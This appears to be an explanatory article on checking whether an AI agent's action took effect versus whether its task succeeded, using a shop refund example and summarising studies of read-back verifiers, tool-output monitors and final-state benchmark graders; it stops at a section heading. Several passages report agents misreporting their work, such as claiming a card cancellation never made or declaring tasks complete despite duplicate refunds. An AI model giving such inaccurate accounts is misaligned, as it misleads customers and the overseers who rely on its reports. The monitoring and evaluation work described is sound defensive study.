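# Verifying that an AI agent's action took effect and verifying that its task succeeded

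## What it means for an action to take effect and for a task to succeed

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent consists of the model, tools it can call, and instructions that govern its behaviour. Some tools only fetch information, such as by querying a transaction database, while others act, such as by updating a record, sending an email or issuing a refund. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes agent systems as able to plan and to take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. These actions act on the environment state, which is everything the agent can change and a checker could in principle read, such as records, files, settings and balances.

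An action's effect is the change it actually caused in the environment's state. Task success means that the agent achieved the requested goal, followed the task's rules and made no unwanted changes. The two need separate checks, and the agent's closing message is not enough to verify either. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight booking. The agent may tell the user that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the reservation exists but is for the wrong day, the action took effect but the task failed.

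### An $80 refund

A customer of an online shop has two orders, one for $200 of lamps and one for a desk. A lamp worth $80 arrived cracked, and the customer asks for $80 back on the lamp order. The shop's agent can look up orders, ask a supervisor for approval, issue refunds and send messages. Shop policy requires a supervisor's approval before any refund above $50. Someone checking the agent's run could try to show five things, from weakest to strongest.

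1. The refund tool returned success. This is an acknowledgement, a response saying that a system received or accepted a request. It can be accurate while the refund the customer wanted does not exist, because the agent typed in the number of the desk order. Or the tool may have queued a request that the payment service rejects an hour later. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, add the case of partial execution, where an operation with several parts applies only some of them and still returns a success code.

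2. A refund record exists with the right order and amount. A read-back, which is a read-only query that follows the action, can show this if it compares the values. Mansoor and colleagues make the point with an invoice: a check that merely finds a row in the table will pass a half-written one, so their condition also demands the right invoice number and amount. But even an exact match can hide a second refund. Under the rules in Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the documentation of a large payment processor, a merchant can issue several refunds against one charge as long as the total stays within the original amount. An agent that retries after a timeout can therefore put two $80 refunds on a $200 order, and a query for a matching record finds one and is satisfied.

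3. Nothing else changed. Here the checker compares whole states and finds no collateral change, meaning a change that the task did not call for. "Nothing else" has to allow for what a proper run leaves behind, in this case an approval entry and a sent message. The comparison can come out clean for an agent that issued the refund first and obtained the approval a minute later, since both sequences leave the same entries unless the checker also reads their timestamps. A run that reaches the required state by breaking a rule is a corrupt success.

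4. Approval came before the refund. To show this the checker needs the execution history, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages and tool calls with the states they produced, or timestamps it can trust. It also needs to know that the approval was for this refund and not for one on the desk. All of this can be in order and the customer still gets nothing, because the card account is closed and the bank sends the money back. Stripe allows up to 30 days for that to happen. In Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, the status "Refunded" means that Stripe has initiated the refund, with no guarantee that it has reached the customer.

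5. The money arrived and the customer's problem is solved. Even these two can separate, if what the customer really needed was a working lamp by Saturday. *Implicit Intelligence* has a similar case from device settings. As *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) reports, successful agents did not stop at enabling captions; they also called up a caption preview to see whether the change had its intended effect in the app.

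The fourth item covers more than permission from a supervisor. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refunds a duplicate charge with the right tool, the right charge, the right amount and a success response, but without first establishing either that the charge was a duplicate or that it was eligible for a refund. The refund was correct only by luck. Under the paper's scoring, an action has support only if the agent obtained every required fact about the right record before acting. For example, reading $49.99 on one charge establishes nothing about another charge, even one for the same amount.

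The five items get stronger only when each is added to those before it, because a later one can hold where an earlier one fails. For example, a refund can exist even though the tool returned an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an HTTP error alone does not prove that nothing happened on the other side. The money can also arrive without any approval. A satisfied customer is good evidence about the lamp but not about whether the agent followed the $50 rule, which the customer has probably never heard of. The success response is only evidence, not a requirement of the task, so a run can succeed without it.

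How far up the list a checker should go depends partly on what it can access. Anthropic's illustrative graders for a refund task cover several levels. They require the refund to have the status "processed" and the support ticket "resolved", and they require the agent to have called the tools that verify identity and issue a refund of at most $100. A language model also scores the explanation and the tone. None of these graders checks the customer's bank account, which doesn't exist when the test runs against a simulated shop.

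### Notation, and two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A verifier is any program, model or person that gives a verdict on an agent's work. It is called a grader in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and a monitor at run time. This section uses a few symbols to distinguish what a verifier reads from what it is supposed to decide.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | initial state | two paid orders, no refund |
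| *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ | the agent's actions, in order | look up the order, request approval, issue the refund, write to the customer |
| *r*ᵢ | response to action *a*ᵢ | "success" |
| *s*ᵢ | state after action *a*ᵢ; *s*ₙ is the final state | after the refund call, one new refund record |
| *h* | execution history | all messages, calls, responses and states |
| *C*ᵢ | postcondition of *a*ᵢ: a statement that must be true of *s*ᵢ if the action worked | an $80 refund exists on the lamp order |
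| *G* | goal of the task: a statement about *s*ₙ, or about the change from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ | the customer has $80 back for the lamp |
| *V* | verdict of a verifier | pass, fail or undetermined |

Mansoor and colleagues use nearly the same symbols to describe how tool responses go wrong. They call a tool atomic if *r*ᵢ faithfully encodes the step from *s*ᵢ₋₁ to *s*ᵢ, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Much agent software assumes that tools are atomic. When a tool is not, the agent has to check *C*ᵢ against the state, not the response. Someone also has to write *C*ᵢ down, because a program cannot infer the correct result from the call alone.

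A task then succeeds if three conditions hold: *G* holds, *h* contains no breach of the rules, and the task called for every change between *s*₀ and *s*ₙ. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) applies a test of this form to simulated office tasks and adds a fourth condition, that the agent's final answer contains the facts the user needs. The rules can require steps that are not in the request. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe that a refund task also requires a confirmation before the refund and a report afterwards, which are stated in the shop's policy but not in the text of the task.

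A false pass is a verdict that accepts wrong work, and a false fail is one that rejects correct work. Both labels depend on what the verdict is about. A read-back that shows the $80 refund on the lamp order correctly confirms *C*₃, the postcondition of the third action, whether or not a supervisor approved. If someone treats that result as a verdict on the whole task, it is a false pass when the approval is missing. Much of the trouble with checking agents comes from using an accurate answer to a small question as the answer to a larger one.

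How much to trust a grader's pass depends on how often the agent fails, as well as on the grader's error rates. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong runs and rejects 5% of correct ones. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, the grader passes 76 correct runs and 2 wrong ones, so about 3% of its passes are false. If a weaker agent succeeds in only 20 of 100, the same grader passes 19 correct runs and 8 wrong ones, so about 30% of its passes are false.

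The third verdict, undetermined, exists because a check that could not run should not count as one that found nothing wrong. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate in a software release pipeline that reported a pass although neither of its two false-positive checks and only six of its eight consistency checks had run. The gate counted violations only among checks that produced a result, so if none did, it counted zero violations. Builds stayed green for about two weeks. The fix compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and made "unable to determine" block the release. A refund monitor that cannot reach the payment database should likewise return undetermined.

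### When the goal holds and the agent did nothing

If a member of staff had already refunded the lamp that morning, *G* would be true in *s*₀, and a run in which the agent does nothing would end in a state that satisfies it. If the colleague instead issues the refund while the agent is still reading the order, *s*₀ and *s*ₙ differ as they should, but the agent did not cause the change. With bank debits, the customer's bank may also return the money. Stripe warns that if a merchant issues a refund while the bank is opening a dispute over the same charge, the customer may receive two credits. A checker who asks only whether the customer has the money back would pass that run, even though the shop would be $80 short.

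Builders of verifiers disagree about whether success requires the agent to have brought about the final state. The pipeline in *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which produces practice tasks for agents, first checks each target against the initial state and revises any task whose target already holds, so that completing it requires a change. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which concerns robots, also gives the verifier both the initial and final states, on the grounds that a final picture of a room cannot establish that the robot moved anything. *SCOUT* (2026), which concerns the safety of agents that operate computers, instead instructs its judge to count a task as a success if the final state meets the requirement, no matter who brought it about.

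Both policies are reasonable, but for different people. The customer wants the $80 and doesn't care who issued the refund, but it matters a great deal to a developer who is testing the agent or training it on the verdicts. Comparing *s*₀ with *s*ₙ rules out the refund from that morning, but not the one a colleague issued during the run. To rule out that one, the developer needs something that links the refund record to the agent's own call, such as the refund number the call returned.

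Sometimes the agent is also right to leave *G* unmet. If the supervisor says no, the agent should issue no refund and tell the customer why. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, therefore scores whether the run reached the requested state separately from whether it was correct under the task's policy, since a safe refusal can be correct. A task author can get much the same result by writing a conditional goal, such as a refund if the supervisor approves and an explanation otherwise. Without that condition, the grader will wrongly fail an agent that correctly withheld the refund.

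### The end-to-end argument

Engineers worried about the difference between a confirmation and a finished job long before AI agents existed. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, treated it as a question of where to put functions in a computer network. They argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with information available to the application at the end points. A version of such a function inside the network may be useful, but only to improve performance.

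The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is the transfer of a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may misread, a program may garble the data while copying it, memory may fail, the network may lose or alter packets, and either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network errors. A check at the ends covers all of these failures: the program on B reads the finished copy back from disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original and restarts the transfer if the two differ. Programmers at MIT had instead trusted checksums that protected each packet between one gateway and the next. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between its buffers, where no checksum applied. This corrupted operating-system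 source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

Delivery receipts are another of their cases. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a short packet whenever it had delivered a message. Applications never found this very helpful, because a sender wants to know whether the receiving application acted on the message, and much can go wrong after delivery. Only the receiving application can issue a receipt that confirms whether it acted. Even a receipt issued closer to the recipient can still leave the sender uncertain. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the standard for email read receipts, warns that the status "displayed" does not guarantee that the recipient read or understood the content.

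A refund call passes through layers of the same kind: the agent calls the shop's refund tool, the tool calls the payment processor, and the processor instructs a bank. Each layer can report only on what reached it. The payment processor has no information about which order the customer meant or whether $80 needs approval, so it will refund the desk even when it works perfectly. Saltzer and colleagues give a similar banking example, in which high-level audits catch both withdrawals from the wrong account and low-level data errors. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) extends the argument to networks in which agents pass tasks to one another. Such a network can screen agents and track their reputations, but it cannot ensure that an answer is correct, since only the application and its human owners have the ground truth.

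Deciding where the ends are takes some care. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and illustrate this with speech. In a live call, a damaged packet is better than a late one because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. Accuracy matters more in a recorded message because the listener cannot ask. For the shop, the processor's ledger is the end point when checking whether the refund call worked. When checking whether the task succeeded, the end points are the customer and the shop's policy, and the ledger is a layer in between.

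Beyond this, the argument is only an analogy. Jeon reads the passage on receipts as describing a report on one proposition that people use as evidence for another, but also notes that Saltzer and colleagues were deciding where to place a function. Their file transfer has an exact test of success, which is that two checksums are equal. Most agent tasks have no such test, because the result has to be compared with what the customer wanted, and part of that is known only to the customer. The source of the "I did it" message also differs. In a network, it comes from the application that did the work, but in an agent system, the customer gets it from the agent, which only requested the work. Zhang and colleagues treat what the agent writes as the evidence it can most easily fake, and when the messages and the database disagree, they go by the database.

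The analogy is weakest for retries. A failed file transfer can start again from the beginning and loses only time, which is why Saltzer and colleagues can treat early checks as a matter of performance. A refund to the wrong person is harder to reverse. The correction is a new action that can itself fail, and it may not undo everything. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* notes, for example, that deleting a record does not retract a message already delivered. For the shop, the approval check therefore has to come before the refund, and inspecting the final state afterwards cannot replace it.

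## Checking at run time that a single action took effect

A shop has to check a refund while its agent is still working if it wants to catch a failure before the agent writes to the customer. The response to the refund call is the first evidence of whether the refund went through, and the weakest.

### Why a success response is weak evidence

Web services answer each request with a numeric status code. Code 200 means the request succeeded. *HTTP status code 202 Accepted* explains that code 202 means the service has accepted the request but has not finished processing it. It also says that HTTP has no standard way to tell the client later whether the request succeeded. A service has to provide its own, such as an address where the client can look up the job's status. Agent software that treats every code in the 200s as success will count a queued refund as a completed one.

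A service can also return a 200 when it has applied only part of an operation or silently ignored part of the request. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent filters with slightly wrong names to 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query scientific databases. Ten of them returned a 200 and the unfiltered count, without any warning. ChEMBL, for example, reported 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225. Counting two other faults, ignored filter values and shortened result pages, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. These were all read requests, but agents act on what they read. If the shop's order search ignored the filter "arrived damaged", an agent told to refund damaged orders could refund every order in the shop.

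After a timeout, the agent has no response, but the write may still have gone through. Reading the data back settles only some of these cases, because many services take a while to show recent changes.

| Response | What may have happened | What an immediate read-back shows |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | the service queued the request, which may still fail | nothing yet, or "pending" |
| 200 | the service applied only part of the operation | a record with missing or wrong values |
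| 200 | the service ignored a parameter | a plausible result for a different request |
| 200 | the network delivered the request twice | two records |
| timeout | the request never ran | nothing |
| timeout | the request ran and the response got lost | the record, unless reads lag behind writes |
| timeout | the request is still on its way | nothing, and a record later |

### The read-back in *Verified Tool Calls*

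Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools, that reads the state back after an uncertain response. The postcondition is a predicate, a true-or-false test *C*(*S*′) of the new state *S*′. For recording an invoice it is

*C*(*S*′) = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = *a*.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = *a*.amount]

where *a* is the call that the agent made. Suppose the agent calls the tool to record invoice 1042 for $1,250, and the service creates the row but crashes before it fills in the amount, leaving $0. A check for the row alone passes, but the predicate compares $0 with $1,250 and fails.

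Now suppose the agent misread the invoice and called the tool with $1,520. The row contains $1,520, which equals *a*.amount, so all three parts of the predicate hold. Because the predicate takes its expected values from the call, it can only detect writes that differ from what the call specified, and it misses errors in the call itself.

The verifier returns true, false or unknown. Unknown covers a state that is inconclusive, typically because the service has not yet made recent writes visible. A verifier can query a database directly, poll an API until the answer settles, or use a language model to interpret a state that has no fixed structure. It only reads, so repeating it does no harm. The wrapper then handles each call as follows:

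1. It sends the call with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat of the same request and avoid carrying it out twice.
2. If the response is a success or a definite failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, the wrapper waits and runs the verifier.
4. On "true" it returns success without retrying. On "unknown" it waits longer and checks again. On "false" it sends the call again with the same key.

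An agent that retries without an idempotency key or a check pays twice if the payment went through and only the response was lost. The wrapper can still miss a failure at step 2, where it accepts a plain success response without reading the state. If the service returned a 200 but left the invoice half-written, the wrapper would never run the predicate that would have caught the error. To catch such errors, a designer has to run the verifier after every write that matters, which adds one read each time.

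Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulated environment with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and 25 runs per setting. The baseline agent retried without checking. One task was to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% and raised task success from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, duplicates fell from 76% to 20% and success rose from 96% to 100%. With the wrapper, every run counted as a success even though a fifth had duplicates, so the success conditions did not always rule out a second copy.

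A separate ablation, which removes parts of a system to see which matter, used only the customer task at the medium fault rate.

| Variant | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the effect seems absent | about 72% | about 28% |

Most of the gain came from checking. The retry was meant to rescue actions that had really failed, but it seems to have made results slightly worse, which Mansoor and colleagues attribute to the extra chance of a duplicate or a new fault. One task and one model are too little evidence to conclude that agents should never retry, but there is good reason to distrust a "false" verdict right after a timeout.

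### When a retry is safe

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) explains that reason. After a timeout, a read-back that finds nothing can mean three things: the call failed for good, it is still running and will complete, or it has completed and the read is out of date. A plain retry is correct only in the first case. In the other two, it creates a duplicate.

They therefore count a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that reusing the same key cannot produce a second effect, or if an authoritative source shows that the original attempt has ended without taking effect. An ordinary "not found" result meets neither condition. In their simulated service, the guarantee covers only repeats with the same content, and only for the 24 hours that the service stores the key.

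Liu, Liu and Lu score the decision separately from its outcome because an unjustified retry can produce a correct outcome by luck. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna saw the valid key next to an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key". Over 40 decisions, it retried with the valid key 10 times, retried with the invalid one 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Each decision was then replayed in all three situations. The 10 justified retries gave 30 correct outcomes, and the 11 unjustified ones gave 11 more, all from the situation in which the original call had failed. A score based only on outcomes would count all 41. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key in all 40 decisions whatever the label.

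*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that reading back more carefully cannot close this gap by itself. Suppose a write without a key times out. In the "lost" world the request never runs, and in the "late" world it runs δ seconds after the timeout. Reads lag behind writes by λ seconds. If the agent's policy always completes the task within *T* seconds in the lost world, the agent must resend the request before *T*. If δ is also greater than *T* + λ, every read up to that moment gives the same answer in both worlds, so the agent resends in the late world too. The original request then runs as well, and the write happens twice.

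If the agent knew an upper limit Δ on how long a request can stay in transit, it could wait Δ + λ seconds, read once and be sure whether the action took effect. Few services publish such a limit.

Li also measured the problem in 25,930 episodes with nine models and six simulated services, using a ledger that recorded every effect that occurred. When only the response had been lost, an immediate read-back could show whether the action had taken effect. The strongest models almost always checked before retrying in this case and left duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. The same strong models left duplicates in 56% of episodes when the request was still in transit and in 74% when the network had delivered it twice. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who gets the second charge back was still charged twice.

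The most effective remedy was to make every write accept an idempotency key. Agents then attached one in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry. Waiting worked when the delay had a short, known limit, but with delays of up to two hours, even an hour of waiting per episode did worse than keys. For the shop, the best protection against a second $80 refund is therefore a refund tool that accepts a key. A monitor that reads the ledger is still useful, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

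### Checks on what a tool returns

Writing a postcondition by hand for every tool takes a lot of work. Three other systems mostly check the data that tools return, and two of them derive their checks from properties that any correct tool must have or from records of past calls.

Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, is part of the harness, the code that runs the agent's tool calls. It uses two kinds of check. An exact check tests a property that every correct API satisfies. Suppose a catalogue holds 90 tumour samples, of which 60 passed quality control. The harness requests the tumour samples that passed, those that did not pass, and all tumour samples. A correct API returns 60, 30 and 90, and the first two add up to the third. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 90 each time, which must be wrong because the first two no longer add up to the third.

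A learned check tests for a regularity found in earlier clean responses, such as a price always being positive. It might fail on a correct but unusual response. SilentGuard estimates the chance of such a false alarm as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of clean examples on which the property held, and sets it to zero for exact checks. If a result fails twice, the harness withholds it when the estimate is at most 1% and otherwise only attaches a warning. A learned check therefore needs at least 98 clean examples before it can withhold a result, and none in the experiments had that many.

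On tasks with injected silent faults, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without protection and in 1.7% with SilentGuard. When the models instead received a warning from the same exact check, 70.1% of runs still gave a wrong count. Their stated confidence dropped and many of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they reported the number anyway. SilentGuard lowered the error rate mostly by refusing to answer, so the share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finalizing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. They also tested a version that automatically repaired bad counts, and on these new faults it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

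This may not carry over well to actions. Dip and colleagues examined 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs and found that 61 allow an exact check. These include all 43 search and list operations but none of the five operations that write data. They describe an exact check for writes, reading the value back, but did not test it or include it in the count. The figure of 61 out of 84 therefore describes how often a harness can check what an agent reads, not how often it can confirm a write such as a refund.

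*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit for a different reason. It gives every tool a contract with a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*, a notation from Hoare logic, which computer scientists use to prove programs correct. The system keeps a list of trusted facts. A tool may run only if *P* holds for those facts, and its result is added to the list only if *Q* holds for the result. With GPT-5.2 on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with realistic tools, the average success rate was 57.0%, but it fell to 52.5% without the preconditions and to 46.2% without the postconditions.

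ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls on that benchmark, 17.6% before they ran and 11.8% afterwards. Rejections for empty results made up 6.3% of calls. Some of these could be mistakes, since an empty list can be the correct answer to "has this customer had any other refunds?" More importantly, ToolGate evaluates *Q* on the returned result and the trusted facts, not on the environment. If the refund tool returns a well-formed confirmation and the refund then fails, *Q* still holds and ToolGate adds a false statement to its trusted facts. Its postcondition is therefore a strict check on an acknowledgement, unlike the read-back in *Verified Tool Calls*.

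*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the results of an agent's tool calls. It learns its checks from clean runs of other tasks or derives them from published data formats. When a result fails a check, the agent still receives it, along with a note that names the broken property and lists other tools that could do the same job. The agent may ignore the note. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step workflows with faulty tools, four models completed 90 of 320 runs (28.1%) with the monitor and 35 of 320 (10.9%) without it. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an online shop, completion rose by 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

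Those averages combine two faults on which the monitor had different effects. In half of the τ-bench retail runs, the fault was an impossible order status, and the monitor raised one model's completions from 6 of 50 to 20 of 50. In the other half, the payment total no longer matched the item prices, and the model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the monitor. Most runs with a wrong total succeeded anyway because the agent did not need the total. A warning can rescue only a run that would otherwise fail, and it can also distract an agent from a run that was going well. With the wrong totals, each of these happened nine times. Across all the studies, the monitor raised completion by 15 to 28 percentage points where agents without it completed at most 16% of tasks, and by at most 6.3 points where they completed 70% or more. Panthi and Abdelfattah made this comparison after seeing the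 results, so it has not been tested as a prediction, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

The list of other tools is probably part of the reason warnings helped here but did almost nothing for Dip and colleagues. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list from the note, completion fell to the level without a monitor, and restoring it added 11.4 points. In the counting tasks of Dip and colleagues, a warned agent that repeated its query got the same wrong number again.

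The monitor also has to notice the fault, and it detected about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults that showed in a structured value, such as a number or a category, but only 6 of 27 that lay inside plausible text. All the injected faults changed what the agent saw, not the environment state, so these results also concern how the agent reads its environment.

### What has to hold before later work relies on a result

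EffectMatch, the system presented in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), checks the environment and requires more than a matching record. It lets a workflow continue after an action only if three requirements hold for that same execution. In the paper's example, an agent has approval to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid".

**The approval is still current.** If the company blocks the vendor after approving the payment, the agent no longer has permission, even though the call is the same. EffectMatch ties each approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution, so an outdated or used approval fails.

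**The outcome is complete, and this execution caused it.** Suppose a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically when data change, inserts a notification whenever an invoice becomes paid. Reading back the invoice would show that it is paid but would not reveal the notification. EffectMatch instead compares the approved changes *A* with all the changes *E* that the execution made within a declared boundary. The verdict is "exact" if *E* is complete and equal to *A*, "diverged" if *E* is complete but different, and "indeterminate" if the system cannot establish that *E* is complete. Repeated changes count separately, so two identical refunds do not match a single approved refund.

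**The verdict has to survive a crash.** If the agent's process crashes after a payment has gone out, the process that takes over needs a saved verdict on whether the payment took effect before it retries or starts the next job. Without one, it has to stop. In one test, 90 runs crashed after saving the correct business data but before saving the verdict. EffectMatch blocked the next step in all 90, which is safe but means someone has to sort out 90 correct results by hand.

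How EffectMatch can respond to a mismatch depends on the system it monitors. In a database, it can hold the changes in an open transaction, check them for a mismatch, and then commit or undo them. A remote payment service doesn't allow this. By the time EffectMatch detects a wrong payment, the money has moved, so it can only record the problem and stop the work that depends on the payment.

In tests on 12 simulated shopping, support and travel tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 that ended in a wrong state. An alternative that undid the work whenever a tool reported an error accepted all 117 wrong runs, because none of the faults made a tool report an error. In ToolSandbox, another benchmark, runs with an extra reminder nobody had requested passed all 12 of the benchmark's own goal checks, but EffectMatch rejected them.

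A review before execution cannot replace a check afterwards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol descriptions of 38 pairs of actions. One action in each pair would have a hidden side effect, but the two descriptions were identical, so the model could only approve both or withhold both. It approved eight pairs and withheld 30, which let eight side effects through and held up 30 harmless actions. Checking the outcomes after execution told the two actions apart in all 38 pairs.

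On local tasks the check added only about one millisecond, not counting model calls or remote services. The hard part is specifying the approved outcomes, *A*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote them by hand for 15 tasks, using the request, the starting data and the business rules. For a larger set of 206 tasks, they used the saved result of a correct run. A live shop has no such result for a new complaint, so someone has to work out the right outcome before the agent acts. The agent must not supply *A*, because the check would then only confirm that the agent did what it meant to do.

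### Why verified actions do not add up to a verified task

Suppose a monitor checks every action in the refund run and finds that all four postconditions, *C*₁ to *C*₄, hold. The agent looked up an order, a supervisor's approval is on file, one $80 refund exists on that order, and the customer has a message. The goal *G* follows only if these four statements imply it, and they don't if the order is the one for the desk. Even when they do, each *C*ᵢ describes the state directly after its own action, and a later action can undo it.

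A read-back from the place where the agent wrote can confirm the write even if that was the wrong place. *DevicesWorld* (2026) tests agents on tasks that span several devices and examines runs that the agent declared complete but that failed the final check. In some of them, the agent produced the right result but saved it on the wrong device of the same type, on the wrong virtual machine or in the wrong folder. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that blocks a call until the agent has matched every person, file or order it needs to a specific record, and that makes the agent ask when the request is ambiguous. This would stop an agent from guessing between two lamp orders, but not from acting on the desk order after wrongly matching the complaint to it on apparently good evidence.

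A monitor that runs only after tool calls cannot detect a call that the agent never made. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated phone calls, one agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one. The log contains one request for a replacement card and no cancellation. The request may well have satisfied its postcondition, but such a monitor would have had no postcondition to check for the cancellation.

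In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a simulated workplace, a user mentioned in a chat that a colleague still hadn't received anything "by email". The agent left out "by email" when it wrote down its objective, and posted the correct information in the chat instead. The message exists and its content is right, but any check derived from the agent's objective will also leave out the email requirement.

The last case shows that the source of the expected values matters more than the thoroughness of the comparison. A monitor that takes these values from the agent's call, as the invoice predicate does, can confirm only that the environment matches the call. EffectMatch can also catch a wrong order or amount because it takes them from the request and the business rules. But this requires interpreting the request, and that interpretation can be wrong too.

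*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. It counts a run as successful if it reaches the intended outcome and every call satisfies its contract and the policy rules. The system checks a plan before the run and then blocks any call that would break a rule. Conformance was 100% for all four models on all three benchmarks, but success ranged from 9.3% to 90.4%. With GPT-5.4-mini on 114 retail tasks, success was 35.1%, so 74 tasks failed although the agent broke no contract or rule. In some of these runs, a blocked call may have left the agent stuck. The checks were still worth having, since SOTERIA's success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

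A monitor of single actions may report the action's effect, the source it read and the time of the read, as in "One refund of $80 exists on order 2217, read from the payment ledger at 14:02." If the monitor has seen only a success code, it should report only that the request was acknowledged. If the read was inconclusive, it should report "undetermined". A monitor that checked all the changes in the tables it covers can add that nothing else in them changed.

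"Task succeeded" is a separate claim about the goal and the rules, and the monitor has no evidence for it. The wording matters because when the monitor reports "task succeeded", a scheduler starts the next job, a manager closes the complaint, and a developer who trains on the verdicts rewards an agent for refunding the desk. Recording the two verdicts in separate fields also makes failures easier to trace. When a task fails, the developer should look first at the tool or the network if an action did not take effect. If every action took effect, the fault more likely lies in how the agent read the request or planned the work.

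## How benchmarks grade an agent by the final state of its environment

A final-state grader compares the environment after an agent's run with a required or reference state. Benchmark designers can grade this way because they invent the task, such as a complaint to a shop, along with the records and the correct result. A shop that receives a new complaint has no saved copy of the right outcome to check its agent against.

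### The procedure

Most final-state graders follow the same steps:

1. Reset the environment to its initial state *s*₀.
2. Run the agent. In customer-service benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions.
3. Read the final state *s*ₙ through a channel that the agent cannot use.
4. Produce the expected result. One way is to replay a reference run, a known correct way of doing the task, from *s*₀ and save the state *e* in which it ends. The other is to write assertions, which are statements that must be true of *s*ₙ.
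5. Compare *s*ₙ with *e*, or evaluate the assertions on *s*ₙ.
6. Return a pass if everything matches and a fail otherwise.

The benchmark must reset the environment before each run, because a refund left on the lamp order from an earlier attempt could let the next agent pass without doing anything. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* therefore requires the benchmark to control the starting state and every way the state can change. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) restores the database of every simulated website before each run, and only the test software has the access token for resetting and inspecting the databases.

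Suppose three agents handle the $80 refund. All of them obtain the approval and write to the customer, and they leave the other records like this:

| Record | Before | Expected after | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refunds on the lamp order | none | one of $80 | one of $80 | one of $80 | one of $80 |
| refunds on the desk order | none | none | none | one of $80 | none |
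| complaint | open | resolved | open | resolved | resolved |
| note on the complaint | empty | "lamp cracked" | "lamp cracked" | "lamp cracked" | "cracked lamp" |

Agent A forgot to close the complaint and Agent B also refunded the desk, so both should fail. Agent C did everything right and only worded the note differently from the reference run. The verdicts depend on how the grader compares the states:

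| Check | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| one named change: $80 refund on the lamp order | pass | pass | pass |
| assertions about the refund and the complaint | fail | pass | pass |
| the same assertions plus a test for collateral changes | fail | fail | pass |
| whole state equals the expected state | fail | fail | fail |

Let *D* be all the changes between *s*₀ and *s*ₙ, *R* the changes that the task requires, and *P* any further changes that it permits. Assertions with a collateral test pass a run if

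*R* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *R* ∪ *P*

This condition means that every required change happened and that every change was either required or permitted. The top two checks in the table test only whether required changes happened, and the check for a named change has just one item in *R*. A whole-state comparison leaves *P* empty and requires *D* = *R*, so it counts the wording of Agent C's note as an error. The collateral test gives three correct verdicts here, but only because someone decided beforehand that any sensible note was acceptable.

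### Graders that compare whole states

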